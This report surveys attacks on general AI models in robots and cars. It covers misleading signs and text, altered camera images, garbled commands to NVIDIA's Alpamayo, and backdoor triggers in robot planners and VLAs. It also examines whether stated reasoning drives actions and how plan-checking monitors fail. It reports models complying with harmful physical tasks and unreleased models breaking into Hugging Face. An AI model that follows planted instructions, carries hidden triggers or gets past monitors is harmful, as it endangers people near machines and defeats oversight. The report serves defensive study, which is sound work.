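In a demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 got a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot on general sale, to behave aggressively through its ordinary camera and microphone. In *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, Antipov (2026) reports that BT6 used two of Google's models for robots, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and didn't need to break into the controller, steal a password or change the robot's software. The article gives no success rates, so the demonstration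 shows that such an attack can work on recent models, but not how often it does.

BT6 also described a failure in which a robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret its operator's commands because of something it saw or heard earlier. This lasting effect could not have appeared in the Singapore study, because every trial started afresh with a single image. It may be the more serious problem for a machine that works all day in public.

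The same team found ordinary security flaws in the robot, some of which let an attacker run code on it over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth without needing a misleading sign. The general model was one of several ways into this robot. It was perhaps not the most powerful, but using it takes less technical skill than the others.

#### Blurred and altered images

Robocurve, which builds open-source tools for evaluating robots, has tested 2026 models on real robot arms, but not with misleading text in the scene. The company reports in its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator that Claude Fable 5, a general model with no special training for the job, could complete simple tasks with a pair of arms and sometimes did better than open VLAs.

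In November 2026 Robocurve gave five models control of a real two-armed robot and asked them to do five things they should have refused, such as serving someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The bottles were empty and nothing was plugged in. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results of 900 trials. The models attempted the dangerous task in 27% of trials with clear camera images, 88% when the researchers blurred the images, and 97% when they digitally replaced the dangerous objects with harmless ones.

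The 97% result is the least surprising, although it sounds like the worst, because a model that receives a convincing picture of a harmless object has no reason to object. An attacker would also need access to the camera feed, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to leave a note. One of the alterations involved text. The researchers gave the bottle of bleach the label of an ordinary drink, and every model then agreed to pour it in every trial. But they changed the label only in the video, so this doesn't measure what a false label on a real bottle would do.

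The blurred images are more worrying because a dirty lens could have the same effect without an attacker. Although the models could no longer identify what they were holding, Gemini 4 Argon carried on in 45% of the blurred trials, and the other four models did so in 97% to 100%. A separate model judged what counted as an attempt, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so these rates measure bad decisions rather than accidents.

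A conventional arm programmed to make the same movements would have refused none of these tasks, with clear images or blurred ones. The models did not attempt the dangerous task in 73% of clear-image trials, which is a fragile benefit of their generality.

#### Refusing in words and complying in action

An earlier Robocurve study, with the University of California, Los Angeles, casts doubt on how far that benefit extends. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) made harmful requests of six models, first in text and then on a real robot. The models refused 72% of the text requests but only 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its robot trials.

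In one of these tasks, which happened to involve reading, the robot had to pour two clearly labeled household chemicals into the same cup. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels correctly in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them. The labels were genuine but had too little influence on what the model did, whereas text had too much influence at the Singapore sorting table. A model can apparently make both mistakes, so simply making it more or less sensitive to text probably won't fix both.

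*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined the point at which models begin to act less safely. It used eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the request was harmless but the scene contained a hazard. Each task came in six forms, ranging from a question in a chat to closed-loop control of a simulated arm. Averaged over six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% of trials in chat to 47% in the simulator. In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model mentioned the danger before going ahead, much as the models tested in Singapore described the notes they followed.

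The rise came from the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% throughout. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model they tested refused less often once it controlled a robot, including the same two OpenAI models in simulation. The tasks and the controls differed between the studies, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

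Both studies affect how to read the Singapore results, although neither involved an attacker's text. Rates from still photographs may poorly predict what the same model does with a robot arm. The low figure for Qwen calls for particular caution, because resisting a note on a table evidently doesn't mean a model is careful in general. In Alt's tests a later model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, was the least safe of the six in every form of the task, reaching 90% in the simulator.

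### The missing tests on production vehicles

CHAI tested a simulated drone, a driving agent that was shown photographs, and a small car in a corridor, all run by off-the-shelf models. No published test found so far has put misleading text in front of a production car with a general model in its driving system. Burbano told the university that the attack "could be a real threat", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

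Pattern attacks that had often carried over to unfamiliar models in the laboratory mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Text might carry over better, since it relies on a general ability to read and not on the quirks of one network. The Singapore results only partly support this, because most notes that worked on one model had little effect on at least one of the others.

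Production cars may also differ in ways that neither study covered. Burbano and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models and left models trained for driving to later work. Such training, or shrinking a model to run on a car's hardware, could make it less likely to follow stray instructions. But a carmaker that wants its cars to handle roadworks has a reason to preserve their ability to read.

Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of self-driving cars struggling to understand road workers who direct traffic with signs. If today's cars often fail to respond to road workers, an attacker's sign may not work much better. That protection would shrink as carmakers, who are trying to fix this problem, made their cars better at following such directions. A carmaker could test whether signs mislead its car by placing both harmless and misleading text beside a closed track and recording where the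 car goes. Outsiders can run this test only if they can get access to the car.

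## Whether step-by-step reasoning protects a driving model

Many of the models in those experiments correctly described a hazard or a stray note and then went ahead anyway. Designers of driving VLAs hope that reasoning before acting will instead help a model notice when an input makes no sense. Engineers could also read the reasoning to find out why the car did what it did.

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's first reasoning model for driving, the company's researchers expected reasoning in text to improve safety, partly because other software could check the reasons while the car was moving. They also expected readable reasons to make the car's decisions easier to interpret.

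### From a scene to a sentence to a path

Outside researchers have mostly studied two published versions of Alpamayo, each with about 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 1 (which some papers call Alpamayo-R1) learned only from examples. For Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

Like the largest Alpamayo, both have a VLM that writes an explanation and a separate decoder that produces the path. NVIDIA calls the explanation a Chain of Causation. It is usually one sentence giving a driving decision and its cause, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. The decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into a path in small steps.

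NVIDIA designed the training examples to give accurate reasons for driving decisions. Annotators picked each decision from a fixed list and could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before it, so they couldn't explain a manoeuvre by something that happened later. In simulations of ordinary driving, with nobody trying to interfere, the reasoning model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only a path.

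However, each layer of the decoder draws on the VLM's internal record of the images, the car's motion and the prompt as well as the reasoning, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The path can therefore follow the stated reason, or it can follow the images and be little affected by the reason. The design doesn't determine which happens.

### More time to reason

The best early evidence that reasoning helps against attackers came from OpenAI in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two of the company's first reasoning models spent on a task before answering, without training them against the attacks. When a web page contained planted instructions, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. More reasoning also made a version that accepted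 images better at classifying adversarially altered pictures. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make a model break its rules at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but still needs a clear law to apply. They also say that a safe model needs to be able to separate instructions from data, and that their method doesn't provide this ability. A handwritten detour board is ambiguous in this way, because a car can't learn who put it there by reasoning for longer.

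Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of stray instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with a budget of 16,000. The prompt explicitly told the model to ignore such instructions, so the correct behaviour was unambiguous.

But longer reasoning also gives an attack more chances to affect the reasoning itself. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token among *L* is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If *p* is set at one in 10,000 for illustration, that minimum is 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this matters little for prompt injection if only the final answer has any effect, but it matters more if the model can act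 while it is still reasoning. When they let models call simulated tools partway through, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. A driving VLA may be closer to this second case, since Alpamayo's decoder uses the reasoning directly and there is no separate final answer to check.

Reasoning also can't restore what the vision encoder has lost. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that a VLM gained little robustness from extra reasoning until the researchers had made its vision encoder more robust. This fits Fernandez and colleagues' finding that the encoder accounts for most of driving VLMs' vulnerability to printed patterns.

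A driving model has little time to reason. The language models improved over hundreds or thousands of tokens, while *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) gives the usual length of an Alpamayo explanation as 7 to 30 tokens. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels less than 3 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who also work at NVIDIA, needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre chip, enough for the same car to travel at least 220 metres. Much of that gap is probably due to research software not tuned for speed. Still, the delay grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reasoning, so a carmaker can't simply let the model reason for longer when the scene is confusing.

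### Garbled text in *ReasonBreak*

In May 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Qualcomm tested Alpamayo with text that was garbled but kept its meaning, and left the camera images unchanged (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, *ReasonBreak*, 2026). Their attacker can alter the digital text that reaches the model and observe its output, but knows nothing about the model's internals and can't add new instructions.

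To garble the text deliberately, an outsider would need access to the software that supplies it, which somebody holding up a cardboard sign does not need. Someone with that access might also be able to do more damage in other ways. Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify this threat model by pointing out that speech recognition and in-car assistants produce imperfect text even without an attacker. But the main tests also garbled the system prompt, which a carmaker would normally write in advance and which no microphone would distort. Navigation commands are a more plausible way in, and garbling those disturbed Alpamayo 1.5's path about as often in recorded scenes (12.4% of the time, against 11.5% in the main tests).

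The study used 195 recorded samples for open-loop tests and 50 clips for closed-loop tests in a simulator. For each recorded sample, the researchers tried up to 100 garbled versions and counted a success if any worked. In the closed-loop runs, they used one random version at each step, which is closer to the effect of a faulty microphone.

| Test and measure of success | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
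|---|---|---|
| Recorded samples: stated reason changed substantially | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Recorded samples: average path error grew by over 1 metre | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop: car over 0.5 metres further off course | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop: car over 3 metres further off course | 32% | 20% |

The headline figures of 72% and 48% use the half-metre threshold, and a car can drift half a metre without leaving its lane. The last row is a better guide to danger because three metres is close to the width of a lane. Simulated runs also differ by chance. The researchers subtracted the error of a run with clean text, but they don't report how often a second clean run would have exceeded the same threshold, so some of the 72% may be ordinary variation. With Alpamayo 1, the garbled text led to about three or four additional collisions, which is worrying but a small number to base a rate on.

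Across the recorded samples, changes in the model's stated reason correlated only weakly with changes in the path. Some garbled inputs altered the reason but barely moved the path. Others moved the path a long way with little change in the reason, and a safety monitor that read only the reasons would have missed these.

Garbling also made the reasoning at least twice as long in 24.8% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10.2% for Alpamayo 1.5, which would delay the car's response. In a few cases, the model produced no reasoning.

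#### Results that favour the models

Malicious instructions in clean text had little effect on either model. In the detailed results, the car's planned path was, if anything, slightly more accurate with malicious prompts, with an average error of 0.84 to 0.88 metres, compared with 0.93 metres for a neutral prompt. Garbled malicious instructions were about as effective as garbled neutral text. The attack apparently worked by disrupting the model rather than by getting it to follow the instructions, which is nearly the reverse of what happened with the notes on the sorting table.

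That is good evidence that not every general model obeys whatever it reads. It is less reassuring if Alpamayo ignores most text, as GPT-5 did in the test by Chang and colleagues, because a passenger's legitimate request might also have little effect. *ReasonBreak* doesn't measure how well the models follow legitimate instructions, and it includes no misleading signs in the camera images.

The newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, was harder to disturb on nearly every measure, but when an attack succeeded, its planned paths fairly consistently became more dangerous. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain both results. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger VLM and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

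The simplest defence was a small program that corrects the text using fixed rules and a short vocabulary before the model receives it. For Alpamayo 1, it reduced the rate of changed reasons from 83.6% to 42.8%, made the path harder to disturb, and added almost no delay. A carmaker could go further and accept only commands from a fixed list, which would make this input about as narrow as the old sign recogniser's output. The researchers didn't test the program against an attacker who knew about it. The program also wouldn't protect against a written sign, because writing in a camera image never passes through the text input.

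### Fog, darkness and camera noise

*Lost in Fog* tested the other hoped-for benefit, that a reasoning model will notice when its input has gone wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of simulated degradation, including fog, darkness, glare and camera noise. The tests involved no attacker, so the results are more about safety than security.

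The stated reason changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the new path differed from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. These distances are large partly because each is the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by 8 (the square root of 64) gives the typical gap at one point, which is about 2.7 metres with a changed reason and 0.5 metres with an unchanged one. The ratio is 5.3 by either measure, which is still large.

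Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose raising an alarm when the model's reason changes. They count a path change as unsafe if it exceeds 5 metres on their measure, or about 0.6 metres per point. They report the following results for the alarm.

| Condition | Reason changed | Unsafe path changes caught | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
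| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The alarm is least reliable when the images are worst, because under severe noise the model could keep producing a fluent, unchanged explanation while its path went wrong. The test also needs a clean copy of the same scene to compare with each degraded image, and a car in fog doesn't have one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the model's explanations from one moment to the next instead, but they haven't tested that.

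The model's explanations never indicated uncertainty when the images were bad. In one example, its first explanation for keeping its distance was the car ahead. With the degraded image, it missed that car, and its explanation was that nothing on the road needed attention. Somebody reading only the second explanation would have no reason to doubt it. At least in this model, explanations were generated without checking whether the evidence for them was good.

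Reasoning did improve the paths. Average path error was about 12% lower with the model's full explanations (2.06 metres) than when they were cut off after one token (2.33 metres). The benefit was about 0.30 metres both with clean images and under severe noise, and somewhat smaller in fog. Reasoning seems to help this model drive better in general, but it gave little extra protection when the input was bad. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because NVIDIA had trained the model to produce an explanation before every path.

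### Whether the reason moves the car

Correlations can't show whether the car acts on its stated reason. The more direct test is to change the reason, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the path changes.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four driving models and measured how far each model's path moved. They compared this with the effect of blanking out the cameras. Changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, after adjusting for the effect of harmless rewording. This was the strongest response of the four models. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the text was removed or replaced with filler than when its meaning changed.

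They also compared the direction each model stated with the direction it took. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The test may understate how often Alpamayo followed its stated direction, because it measured where the path ended, and many of the model's stated manoeuvres are small nudges around an obstacle, which NVIDIA defines as temporary. A car that moved left around a parked van and then returned to its lane could count as a failure.

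*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, calling the reasoning of the driving VLAs it tested "functionally decorative". For the same scene, the models produced nearly identical paths whether the reasons they were given called for emergency braking or hard acceleration, as long as they had either the images or the car's recent motion.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *VLADriveBench*, a 2026 Uber paper by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues. They replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 while it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, reasoning about a nonexistent car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The researchers then put obstacles in the road and replaced the model's reasoning with a statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle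 of the lane in three of four, though it had always stopped for them when it used its own reasoning. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are probably upper limits. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so simulated images may have given it weaker visual evidence than usual and let the text influence it more. That could explain much of the difference from the results of Manalu and colleagues, who used real footage. An outsider also couldn't replace the model's reasoning this way without access to its internals. None of these studies tested whether a misleading sign could produce the same false reason and then the same crash.

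ORION shows the risk of judging a model's reasons by how well they match its driving. Of the three models Uber tested, ORION gave reasons that agreed most consistently with its actions. But when the researchers shuffled the words of one explanation into nonsense, the explanation had practically the same effect on the path as before. The reasons and actions matched because both came from the same images.

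Carmakers face a trade-off. The more a car's path depends on the model's reasoning, the more informative the stated reasons are, but the more an error in the reasoning can affect the steering. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to replaced reasoning three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo 1, so NVIDIA's training seems to have made the stated reasons more informative and errors in them more dangerous.

### What a stated reason is evidence of

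*Lost in Fog* found a strong link between changed reasons and changed paths, while *ReasonBreak* found a weak one. Both results can hold if the link comes mostly from the camera images. Fog degrades the images, which both the reason and the path depend on, so the two tend to change together. Garbled text leaves the images alone and can disturb one without the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj caution that the link they found is a correlation and that neither output necessarily controls the other.

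A model's stated reason can therefore be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the action. If a car's explanation switches abruptly from following a lorry to driving on an open road while the lorry is still there, something has probably gone wrong. A steady, sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the path is good, because an attacker who disturbed only the path would leave the explanation looking normal.

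Software could compare a model's stated reason with its planned path before the car moves, which would catch a model that says it will stop but plans to accelerate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines this kind of monitor and points out that the reasons refer to things in the scene, while the path is only a list of coordinates. The monitor has to know where a lorry is before it can tell whether the car is keeping its distance. It also can't detect a mistake that the reason and the path share. If the model mistakes a prank sign for a real closure, says the road is closed and plans to turn off, the reason and the path will still match.

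Better training might strengthen the connection between the reasons a model gives and the path it chooses. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes using a rule-based planner to choose the path in each training example and taking the reasons from the planner's internal steps, so that every example gives the true cause of the movement. A model trained on these examples could still learn to produce the reason and the path separately, and only tests like those by Manalu and colleagues would reveal this.

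After a crash, investigators can read the reason the model wrote just before it acted. To find out whether that reason made the car turn, they would have to rerun the model on the same recording, changing the reason in one run and the images in another.

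## What changes when many machines share one general model

Misleading signs, printed patterns and garbled commands all reach a machine while it is working. A general model can also contain a weakness before the machine is switched on, because the company that builds the machine usually adapts a base model that somebody else trained. The company then either runs its own copy or pays to use one over a network. An attacker might interfere at any of these steps, and the same base model may end up in many companies' products.

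### What arrives with the model

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when it encounters a particular word or object but work normally otherwise. An attacker could instead alter a model's weights (its trained parameters) before other people download them. Many developers get weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that unreleased OpenAI models broke into the site in July.

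A downloaded model often includes program code as well as weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes how later products can inherit dormant logic in that code through ordinary reuse, even if the training data was clean. The libraries that load models can also have flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in one library that let a malicious model run code on any machine that loads it.

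If a model is too large to run on a robot, the robot needs a network link to a server. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, had a flaw in this link. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the robot and the server exchanged data without encryption or any check on who was sending it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and let anyone who could reach the server over the network run their own code on it. This was a conventional software flaw, but it was in a link that a sign recogniser small enough to run inside a car doesn't need.

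Renting a hosted model adds other risks. Liu and colleagues list stolen credentials, outages and the substitution of a different model. An outage could affect every customer's machines at once, even if no one attacks.

### Hidden triggers in robot planners

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested hidden triggers in language models that plan a household robot's tasks (*MuTRAP*, accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026). They compromised only a small add-on, a set of extra parameters that adapts the shared base model to one kind of job. They left the base model itself untouched, so inspecting it would not reveal the trigger.

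The experiment covered seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with two trigger words for each. An attack counted as successful only if the plan included every step of the harmful sequence. Success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The two reasoning models were only slightly harder to compromise, at 97.3% to 98.8%. Without a trigger word, each model behaved normally on at least 99.4% of requests.

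A buyer who tested the robot before using it would probably have found nothing wrong. On six simulated household tasks, the compromised versions of five models completed 2 to 7 percentage points more of their plans than the clean versions did. The difference is probably due to chance, since results on individual tasks varied widely in both directions, but good performance is still no evidence that a model is clean.

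This attack is harder than leaving a note on a table because it requires two kinds of access. The attacker has to supply the add-on's training data or control the service that trains it, and somebody later has to get the trigger word into a request to the robot. The damage is limited to robots that use that add-on.

A trigger in the base model could spread much further. With earlier attacks, developers could often remove the trigger by retraining the model on their own clean data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger designed to survive this retraining in three base VLAs. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm, compared with 38.8% and 36.6% for an earlier method. When no trigger was present, the compromised model completed 95.0% of one set of simulated tasks, close to the clean model's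 96.4%.

These success rates measure how far the robot's task completion fell when the trigger was in view. A robot that simply failed the task would therefore count the same as one that did what the attacker wanted. Even so, the result undermines the idea that each company's own training removes backdoors inherited from the shared model.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking where training data came from, verifying that nobody has altered the weights, searching for triggers, and testing again after retraining. Verifying the weights only shows that the file matches the one the publisher released, which doesn't help if the publisher's copy was compromised.

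### Checking the plan with a second model

Another approach is to look for the trigger's effects instead of the trigger itself. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built by several of the same Binghamton researchers. A second language model checks the robot's plan for harmful actions. In the simplest version, it receives the whole plan at once. The full version removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one step at a time and keeps a record of how each step changes the room. This is meant to catch harm that is spread out over a long plan, such as pouring bleach into a cup and using the cup for coffee many steps later.

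The researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans, some obvious and some scattered among innocent steps. They then tested six judge models. When given the whole plan, the best three caught 85.5% to 95.5% of the harmful plans. Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7%, while Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4 caught only about half.

Checking step by step helped the three weaker judges, but it made the stronger three worse.

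| Judge model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

These judges treated harmless steps, such as walking towards a rubbish bin, as suspicious. All six models did worst on plans to throw away something valuable, like keys or a phone, perhaps because throwing things away is a normal chore.

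False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home than the table suggests, because almost every real plan is harmless. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini's whole-plan results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one real plan in 1,000 were harmful, the model would raise about 76 false alarms for every harmful plan it caught, and most owners would soon turn it off.

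Neither Binghamton paper reports testing the judge on plans from a planner with a hidden trigger, so how well the defence works against the group's own attack is unknown. The judge also needs an accurate description of the room and must be trustworthy. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model. In the Binghamton attack the base model stays clean, so a judge could safely use it without the add-on. If the base model is compromised, like those Zhou and colleagues tested, a judge that uses it might be compromised too. A VLA also may not produce a written plan for the judge to check.

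### Attacks that carry over between driving models

If companies used different models, an attacker would ideally have to develop a new attack for each one. Fernandez and colleagues tested this in their transfer study with the three driving VLMs from their patch comparison, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They showed patterns made for each model to the other two. The table gives the share of frames at a pedestrian crossing in which the model recommended the attacker's chosen action.

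| Pattern made for | Shown to Dolphins | Shown to OmniDrive | Shown to LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

A pattern made for a different model worked about 65% of the time on average, compared with 77% for one made for the model itself. Success rates were one to three percentage points higher in a motorway scene.

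The paper's headline transfer rate of 73% to 91% is a pattern's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for, not a share of frames. The pattern made for LeapVAD did slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so its rate should be 101% by this formula, but the paper lists 85%.

Fernandez and colleagues think that attacks carry over best between models with similar vision encoders, and they group Dolphins with LeapVAD on that basis. But patterns succeeded more often between OmniDrive and LeapVAD (68.5% and 72.1%) than between Dolphins and LeapVAD (62.1% and 65.2%), which doesn't fit that explanation very well. These differences may not mean much, because each pairing had only five simulated drives. Still, a carmaker shouldn't assume that an unusual encoder will protect it.

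They also combined the three models' predictions and found that attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems. Voting only helps when each model is usually right, so if a pattern fools each of the three models 65% of the time, at least two will be wrong about 72% of the time even if their errors are independent.

The carry-over is much higher than for the pattern attacks on commercial cars or the notes on the Singapore sorting table, possibly because every test in the transfer study used the same simulator and panel positions. Like the patch comparison, the study had no harmless poster as a control, so some of the apparent carry-over may be a reaction to any strange poster.

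### One flaw in many fleets

Sharing a model may not change how many machines an attacker affects on average, but it makes a very large failure much more likely. Suppose ten companies run fleets of equal size, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds a serious attack on any given model. If every fleet has its own model and the discoveries are independent, an average of one fleet is affected each year, and the chance that all ten are affected in a given year is one in ten billion. If all ten share a model, the average is still one fleet a year, but the chance that all ten are affected at once is 10%. If the fleets had separate models but attacks on one often worked on the others, the chance of all ten being affected would fall in between.

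The 10% would probably change, though. A model used in ten fleets is a more attractive target than a model used in one, and more people are looking for its flaws.

Machines that share a flaw may not all fail at the same moment, because an attacker may have to repeat the attack in many places to affect the whole fleet. A pattern on an advertising panel affects only the cars that drive past it, and a hidden trigger has to appear in front of each robot or in its instructions. A compromised hosted model, however, could send bad plans to every connected machine without anyone going near them.

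Models that look different may also share parts. OmniDrive builds on Meta's Llama 2. LeapVAD combines open models from Alibaba's Qwen family with OpenAI's GPT-4, which it reaches over a network. A company that bought two driving systems to avoid depending on one supplier could still find the same model inside both.

### Flaws that narrow machines share

Machines can also share flaws that don't depend on a general model, such as those found in Unitree humanoid robots and Shark robot vacuums. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to take full control of the humanoid robot, one of them starting over Bluetooth. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that the Bluetooth attack needed no password and worked on firmware up to version 1.5.2, so every robot of that type with the old firmware was exposed.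 It also reports that Shark robot vacuums could command each other.

Narrow components can also inherit flaws from software libraries they share with general models. In September 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued one about Transformers, a widely used library for running ordinary vision and audio models as well as chatbots. The library could save an outsider's code to a computer before the user had agreed to it, although it still wouldn't run the code without permission (CERT/CC, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, 2026).

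The evidence on narrow components mostly covers single products and gives little indication of how often different manufacturers buy the same sign recogniser or motor controller. General models seem to be used in more kinds of machine than narrow components are. Google's Gemini models read gauges for Spot, helped to train Waymo's driving VLM and ran the robot dog in the Black Hat demonstration, and few narrow components would be useful in all three. However, these are different versions of Gemini doing different jobs, so an attack on one might not work on the others.

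### More scrutiny and faster fixes

The best argument for sharing a model is that more people examine a popular one, and its developer can afford a larger security team than a small robot maker can. The warnings about LeRobot, Diffusers and Transformers are evidence that outsiders look for flaws in popular software and publish what they find, but also that such software can have serious flaws. The Transformers flaw was present in every version from 4.49.0 to 5.8.1.

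Scrutiny probably works less well for hidden triggers than for flaws in a software library. People can read a library's code, but a trigger is spread across the model's weights, which nobody can read directly. Ordinary use doesn't help much either, because even a million users won't see the model misbehave if none of them produces the trigger. Outsiders can at least test downloadable weights as thoroughly as they like, but with a hosted model they can only send requests and examine the answers.

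Flaws are easiest to fix when the model is hosted, because the developer can correct it once and every connected machine gets the new version. Boston Dynamics updates Spot's inspection models in the cloud this way. Conventional robots can be slower to fix. The Hacker News noted in August that nobody had verified which firmware versions fixed the Unitree flaws. But anyone who gained control of a central update system could use it to distribute a compromised model.

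When other companies build their own versions of a downloaded model, a trigger in the base model can survive in those versions, and a later correction to the base model won't reach them. Each company has to learn that its product contains the flawed model, then adapt the corrected one and test it again. For a car, that could mean repeating much of the safety testing, and the cars would keep using the flawed model in the meantime unless the carmaker took them out of service.

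## General models as advisers in industrial plants and medical care

General models in industrial plants and hospitals mostly have no direct control over equipment. They answer questions, summarise records and recommend actions, and an operator, engineer or clinician decides what to do. An attacker can still affect the physical process by using the model to mislead that person. Suppose an attacker plants text in a supplier's service bulletin, and a plant assistant that processes the bulletin then wrongly attributes a high-pressure alarm to a faulty sensor. If the operator believes this and overrides the alarm, the pressure keeps rising.

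An attack through a model's advice takes an extra step, because the attacker has to mislead the model and then the person it advises. How much protection this step adds depends on how well people check the advice.

### When approval is a real check

Having a person approve a model's recommendations is a real check only if that person could reach a different conclusion. To do so, they need independent evidence, time to examine it and the skill to interpret it. For example, an operator with a second pressure gauge can quickly find out whether an alarm is genuine. This isn't possible if the operator can only ask the assistant to explain itself, because an attacker who manipulated the recommendation has probably manipulated the explanation too.

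US law applies a similar test to software that advises doctors. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria for leaving such software unregulated. One is that the software should let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Regulators doubt that people do this reliably. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security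 Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, warns that plant operators who depend on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. These are expert warnings rather than measurements, and the guidance gives no figure for how often operators accept bad advice.

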